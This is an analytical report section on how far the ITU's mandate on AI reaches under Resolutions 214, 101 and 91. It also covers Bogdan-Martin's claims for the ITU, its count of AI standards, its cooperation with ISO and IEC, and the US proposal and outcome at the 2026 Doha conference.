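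Trustworthiness appears only in the preamble. The Internet Society's *ITU World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly 2024 (WTSA-24)* (2024) explains in its table of outcomes that preamble clauses do not require action, but that delegates can cite them in later meetings to justify new work. The assembly also told study groups, including 13, 17 and 20, to coordinate their discussions of "trust" and "trustworthiness", though not specifically for AI. It declined to order work on indicators of trustworthiness but did not forbid it, and Study Group 21 later took up that work.

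The Internet Society, which supports an open internet run by many kinds of organizations, concluded that the resolution limits the ITU to AI in support of telecommunications/ICTs, although several proposals had been broader. It still advised watching the study groups, because their work depends on what members propose.

### Resolution 91 in Baku

A year later, governments took the argument to ITU-D, the development sector, at its conference in Baku in November 2025. Egypt proposed a resolution, and Kuwait, Mozambique, Uganda, Sudan, South Africa, Tanzania, Tunisia and Zimbabwe joined it in a second version, *Draft New Resolution on AI for Development* (2025). Within a week the negotiated text had a narrower title, ITU's *New resolution on AI Technologies in Telecommunication Development* (2025).

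MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development* reports that the talks took more than ten days and twelve formal sessions, and that Egypt had to answer concerns from regional groups and individual countries. The article's term for the outcome, a "binding recommendation", is misleading because Resolution 91 directs the work of the ITU's development sector but does not oblige any country to regulate AI or adopt a standard.

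The ITU-D resolution's scope follows Resolution 214. According to the text quoted in the Internet Society's *World Telecommunication Development Conference 2025 (WTDC-25) Summary Issues Matrix* (2025), ITU-D's work on AI "should remain aligned" with that mandate, and the same two tasks reappear. Within those limits, the resolution directs the development bureau to use its expertise in policy guidance, building infrastructure and training to help governments assess how ready they are for AI, set goals and plan the networks they need.

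This is fairly close to what developing countries had asked for in Dubai. They can now go to the ITU for advice on adopting AI, and the advice may include policy. But the resolution ties this advice to telecommunications/ICTs, so a ministry deciding whether to trust an AI system to grade exams or approve loans would have to look elsewhere for most of the advice it needs.

### What the resolutions allow

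Together, Resolutions 214, 101 and 91 clearly permit the ITU to standardize AI in telecommunications and to help countries build the networks that AI requires. Y.3172 falls within that mandate, as does a standard for predicting the quality of a phone connection. A general management standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 does not, because it has no tie to telecommunications.

The cases in between are harder to judge. Study Group 17's work on identity for AI agents arguably qualifies, since agents log in to services over a network. Robots and video surveillance systems usually have a network connection too, but so does nearly every modern AI product, so the limit would exclude almost nothing if a connection were enough. Neither Resolution 214 nor Resolution 101 defines telecommunications/ICTs, so members decide what qualifies one proposal at a time, in study groups where attendees tend to want the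 work to go ahead.

The instructions in Resolution 214 and Resolution 101 do not make the ITU the leader on AI standards generally. In both resolutions, governments noted that many other organizations were writing AI standards within their own mandates, and they told the secretariat to look for ways to cooperate. The secretariat describes the ITU's position more generously in its December 2025 report to the working group, which lists all three resolutions as references and begins by placing the ITU "at the leading edge" of AI since 2017. Governments meeting in Dubai the following year failed to agree on what the ITU should do in AI.

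## The case for an ITU lead and the dispute in Doha, 2023 to 2026

Bogdan-Martin tends to claim less for the ITU than her secretariat does. Since taking office in January 2023, she has mostly presented it as a place where governments, companies and UN agencies can meet.

### What Bogdan-Martin has claimed

Shortly before the July 2023 summit, Bogdan-Martin called Geneva "well positioned to move complex governance issues forward" in *For the responsible and inclusive development of AI now*, presenting the city as a place to convene discussions. Robert Trager, who moderated a day of governance talks at the summit a year later, recalls in ITU's *AI Governance Day* that she asked for "guardrails" on AI at the 2023 summit, a request that did not amount to an offer to build them.

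In her 30 May keynote, *AI for Good Global Summit 2024*, Bogdan-Martin (2024) called AI for Good "the largest UN system multi-stakeholder platform on AI". This comes close to claiming that the ITU leads, but only as host of the largest meeting place. The next day the ITU quoted her as saying that "all voices need to be at the AI table", which is also about convening.

In July 2025, the week President Trump announced a plan for light regulation of AI, ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin told an interviewer that the world urgently needed "the right framework" and "a global approach", Dawn reported. She thought the ITU was well placed to facilitate discussion of that approach, according to News Central TV.

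By 2026 she was talking mainly about cooperation. After that year's summit she called international cooperation "our most powerful tool", according to the ITU. At the opening of the Doha conference on 9 November, she said that "no country, and no institution" could make communication networks resilient on its own, according to Xinhua's *Int'l telecom body chief urges cooperation to bridge digital divide* (2026). On AI and other new technologies, she asked for more dialogue and cooperation, according to the agency's Chinese-language report, *国际电联秘书长呼吁共建普惠性数字未来* (汪, 2026).

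The case for an ITU lead therefore has to be put together from her arguments for convening. These are that nearly every country is a member of the ITU, developing countries have a place in it, it has long technical experience, and it belongs to the UN.

### Members, training and experience

Near-universal membership makes the ITU a fair place to debate AI, but it doesn't make agreement easier. At the 2026 summit, an interviewer asked Annalena Baerbock, president of the UN General Assembly, how the UN could give poorer countries real power over AI's rules. She answered that agreement among the UN's 193 members was "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). The ITU, with 194 members, faces the same difficulty. Membership is also a poor guide to who does the technical work, because a country has to send an engineer to a study group to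 change a draft.

The ITU can point to the training and practical help it gives developing countries. A project funded by Japan trained 253 people from 16 countries in AI technology and standards in 2025, with workshops in India, Malaysia, Bhutan and Cambodia. Participants in a course on AI governance draw up five-year plans for their countries, and the first edition drew people from 33 countries. In Lesotho, the ITU and the UN's food agency are providing an AI advice service for small farmers.

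This help is real, and governments asked for some of it in Dubai in 2018. But helping developing countries learn about and use AI does not show that they have a say in the rules, which is the claim. A count of the drafts that those countries proposed or changed would test it directly, but the secretariat's yearly AI report does not include one.

ITU's *Flagship United Nations AI event kicked off in Geneva at historic moment* quotes a summit keynote that makes the argument from experience: "ITU was there when the telegraph took off". This is a good argument for putting the ITU in charge of standards for AI in networks, where its engineers know the equipment, but a weak one when the task is evaluating a chatbot's medical advice.

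### What the ITU counts as an AI standard

The secretariat also cites its total of over 470 AI standards and related publications as evidence of technical strength. That total includes drafts, and the ITU does not say how many approved Recommendations there are. The only subtotal in its report is for Study Group 21, which has about 150 "AI-related" Recommendations, roughly a third of the 470. Other study groups have approved some too, such as Y.3172, so the approved total is higher than Study Group 21's figure.

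"AI-related" is also a loose description. It clearly covers F.748.44, a Recommendation from March 2025 on benchmarking foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. It could also cover a Recommendation on a video system with one recognition feature. Nobody can tell from the published total how many Recommendations are about AI itself, so 470 should not be quoted as a count of them.

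The ITU could probably supply the missing figure easily. The shared standards database lets users search by issuing body and stage of development, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Filtering for the ITU's finished standards would give at least a first count.

### The joint work with ISO and IEC

That database had over 700 entries in 2025 and has grown since. It is one of several joint projects under the World Standards Cooperation, an arrangement among the ITU, ISO and IEC. Another is the yearly International AI Standards Summit, first held alongside the 2024 assembly in New Delhi. The second summit, in December 2025, adopted the Seoul Statement on developing international AI standards, a declaration that sets no technical requirements.

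A separate collaboration works on AI and the authenticity of multimedia. Its first results are two papers on standards for detecting deepfakes, one on policy and one technical. The subject suits joint work because a picture passes through many systems. A camera might add a label recording where an image came from, but the label is useless if a messaging service strips it when compressing the file. The people who standardize image formats therefore have to agree with those who standardize transmission.

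So the ITU can cooperate with its main rivals, but these arrangements do not divide up the field or make the ITU the senior partner. If an ITU study group and SC 42 both want to write a standard on evaluating models, the database will show the overlap, but both can carry on.

### The ITU's part in the UN talks on AI

The ITU's place in the UN has given it a more definite role. The General Assembly set up two bodies on AI, a scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The ITU serves in the joint secretariat for both, with UNESCO and the office of the UN Secretary-General's technology envoy. The ITU and UNESCO also support a working group that coordinates AI activities across more than 60 UN bodies.

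The General Assembly approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against, according to AP (2026). The ITU says it took an active part in the selection. The panel first met online on 3 March and warned in its first report that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growth, according to IISD.

It presented the findings at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The ITU and UNESCO coordinated the preparations, and the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the process. In *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Bogdan-Martin (2026) welcomed the delegates "on behalf of ITU".

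This is the best supported of the four arguments, at least as an argument for the ITU as a convener. Governments gave the UN work to do on AI, and the ITU is helping with it. But the ITU shares the secretariat role, and a secretariat arranges meetings and drafts papers. The scientists decide on their findings, and governments decide what to do about them. The next Dialogue will be in New York in May 2027.

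The secretariat says it needs more money to keep up. In 2026 the ITU Council divided more than 11 million Swiss francs of the previous year's savings among many uses, including short-term staff for AI for Good (ITU, 2026). Steady growth will be harder to pay for. The Council of the EU's *ITU's plenipotentiærkonference 2026* (2026) calls for zero nominal growth in the contribution unit, the amount used to calculate each member's fee. If that position prevails, the ITU will have to pay for extra AI work from savings, other programmes or voluntary money, including from sponsors.

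### Overlap, China and speed

The EU also wants the ITU to avoid duplicating other organizations' work. The Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) makes a similar case about the internet, opposing any extension of the ITU's mandate into work that groups of engineers, companies, governments and civil society already do together.

Supporters of the ITU's role usually reply that it coordinates with ISO and IEC and gives a seat to ministries that have none there. That is a fair defence of joint work on deepfakes. It is a weaker defence of F.748.44, because an engineer can benchmark a foundation model on a computer with no network connection. If that standard belongs in the ITU, almost any AI standard would seem to.

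F.748.44 is also relevant to the complaint about Chinese influence. Stokel-Walker reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-backed institute, leads the effort to turn it into a working test system. The new focus group on embodied AI also has Chinese leadership. The one on the identity of AI agents has more mixed backing, from Huawei and China Mobile but also from the French company Thales and the French and Korean governments.

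Control over a benchmark matters because whoever writes it decides what counts as a good model. For example, a test might give 90 points for exam questions and 10 for refusing to help with cyberattacks (these weights are invented). A model that helps every attacker could still score 90 per cent, and a ministry comparing products may never notice the problem.

Arnaud Taddei of the US company Broadcom, who chairs Study Group 17, puts some of the responsibility on the West. He complained at the summit that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is, while his Chinese friends "have planned it, they have organized themselves". He has a point, because the four-week last call protects a country only if it has someone read the drafts. Chinese participants are doing nothing improper by attending. The risk is that a text passes as the agreement of 194 countries when few of them examined it.

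Critics also object to who joins governments at the ITU. The AI for Good Global Commission has more than 40 members, including heads of state, UN leaders and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese manufacturer ZTE, but nobody from civil society or universities. Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics, who signed an open letter protesting their absence, argued that civil society groups are the first to hear from people harmed by AI. DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment July to August 2026* (2026) adds that the commission's relationship to the UN's scientific panel is unclear.

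Leaving academics and campaigners off the commission does limited damage, because the commission cannot make rules. But the omission is odd for an organization whose head says that all voices need to be at the table, and appointing some would have been easy.

Speed is another concern. Anja Kaspersen of IEEE told the summit that AI's infrastructure moves "at the pace of capital rather than the pace of institutions". ITU officials do not really dispute this. Tomas Lamanauskas, Bogdan-Martin's deputy, said binding global rules are essentially out of reach in the present political climate. Bilel Jamoussi, deputy director of the standardization bureau, argued that standards are therefore the most practical place to start.

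A slow ITU standard may well be better than a treaty that never arrives, but the alternatives also include SC 42's standards and the practices companies adopt in the meantime. Delay is a bigger problem for benchmarks, which may be out of date by the time members approve them, than for digital identity for agents, which needs rules that remain stable for years so that services can rely on them.

### The US proposal for Resolution 214

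In 2018, governments argued over whether to exclude AI governance from the ITU's work, and the United States reopened that question for the Doha conference. On 22 September 2026, Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and that AI would now be called "super intelligence". Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, notes that the leaders who spoke after him kept saying "artificial intelligence".

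The US government took both ideas to the ITU. Anthony Rutkowski, a consultant, described its proposal a week before the conference in CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*. It would have made three changes to Resolution 214:

- "Super intelligence" would replace "artificial intelligence".
- References to shared concerns would go.
- The ITU could no longer do work in support of AI governance, regulation or ethics.

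The new name would have caused confusion. Most researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, but Resolution 214 is partly about software that predicts how busy a base station will be. The term "artificial intelligence" would also have remained in the 2024 and 2025 resolutions and in ISO and IEC standards.

The ban was the more serious change. Because Resolution 214 does not address governance, the ITU has been free to run its governance course, advise on national AI strategies and help organize the Global Dialogue. A ban would have put much of this work in doubt. It might also have meant that the ITU's own highest conference had forbidden a job the General Assembly had given it. Standards such as Y.3172 would probably have been unaffected.

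Part of the US position is reasonable, since the limits in Resolution 214 are vague and UNESCO already works on AI ethics. But a government can keep the ITU from writing general ethics standards without stopping it from teaching regulators in poorer countries, many of whom have few other places to ask. The proposal was also a reversal, since in 2022 the United States and Canada had submitted one of the texts that became Resolution 214.

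Five more proposals on the resolution came from the African Telecommunication Union, the European conference CEPT, Australia, the Arab States, and jointly from China, India and Viet Nam. Rutkowski calls them all "modest". Australia, which had joined the United States and Canada in a draft on AI at the 2024 assembly, now submitted its own proposal. China and India had previously worked together on the Asia-Pacific safety draft.

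In June, European governments had also set out wider positions for Doha, in the same EU document that opposes higher fees. They wanted the ITU to keep to its mandate, as the United States did. Unlike the United States, they supported its work with other UN agencies on trustworthy, human-centred AI for sustainable development, citing the AI for Good summits as an example. They also wanted the ITU's output to fit with existing regulation, and referred to the EU's AI Act.

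### What governments decided in Doha

Governments re-elected Bogdan-Martin with 164 of the 173 votes cast, according to Pham in *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general*. The vote showed strong support for her as head of the ITU, but it is much weaker evidence of support for the AI programme, because a government could vote for her and still want the programme to be smaller.

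*Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) lists three AI priorities among those agreed at the conference, which closed on 27 November. The ITU is to promote the secure and interoperable use of AI, support international standards and best practices that make ICTs more efficient and resilient, and help developing countries build skills. The priority on standards stays close to what the earlier resolutions allowed, but the summary does not link the one on secure use to telecommunications.

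Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026) reported that governments had agreed to expand the ITU's AI work. The published priorities do not show whether governments also restricted that work. They do not mention governance, regulation or ethics, but a short list of things to do would probably not include a ban even if governments had agreed to one.

The outcome of the dispute would be in Resolution 214, if governments revised it, but the final text is not public. Of the 179 member states that attended, 158 signed the Final Acts, the conference's official texts. The ITU posted a provisional version of the Final Acts on 27 November, but only authorized users can open it, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*.
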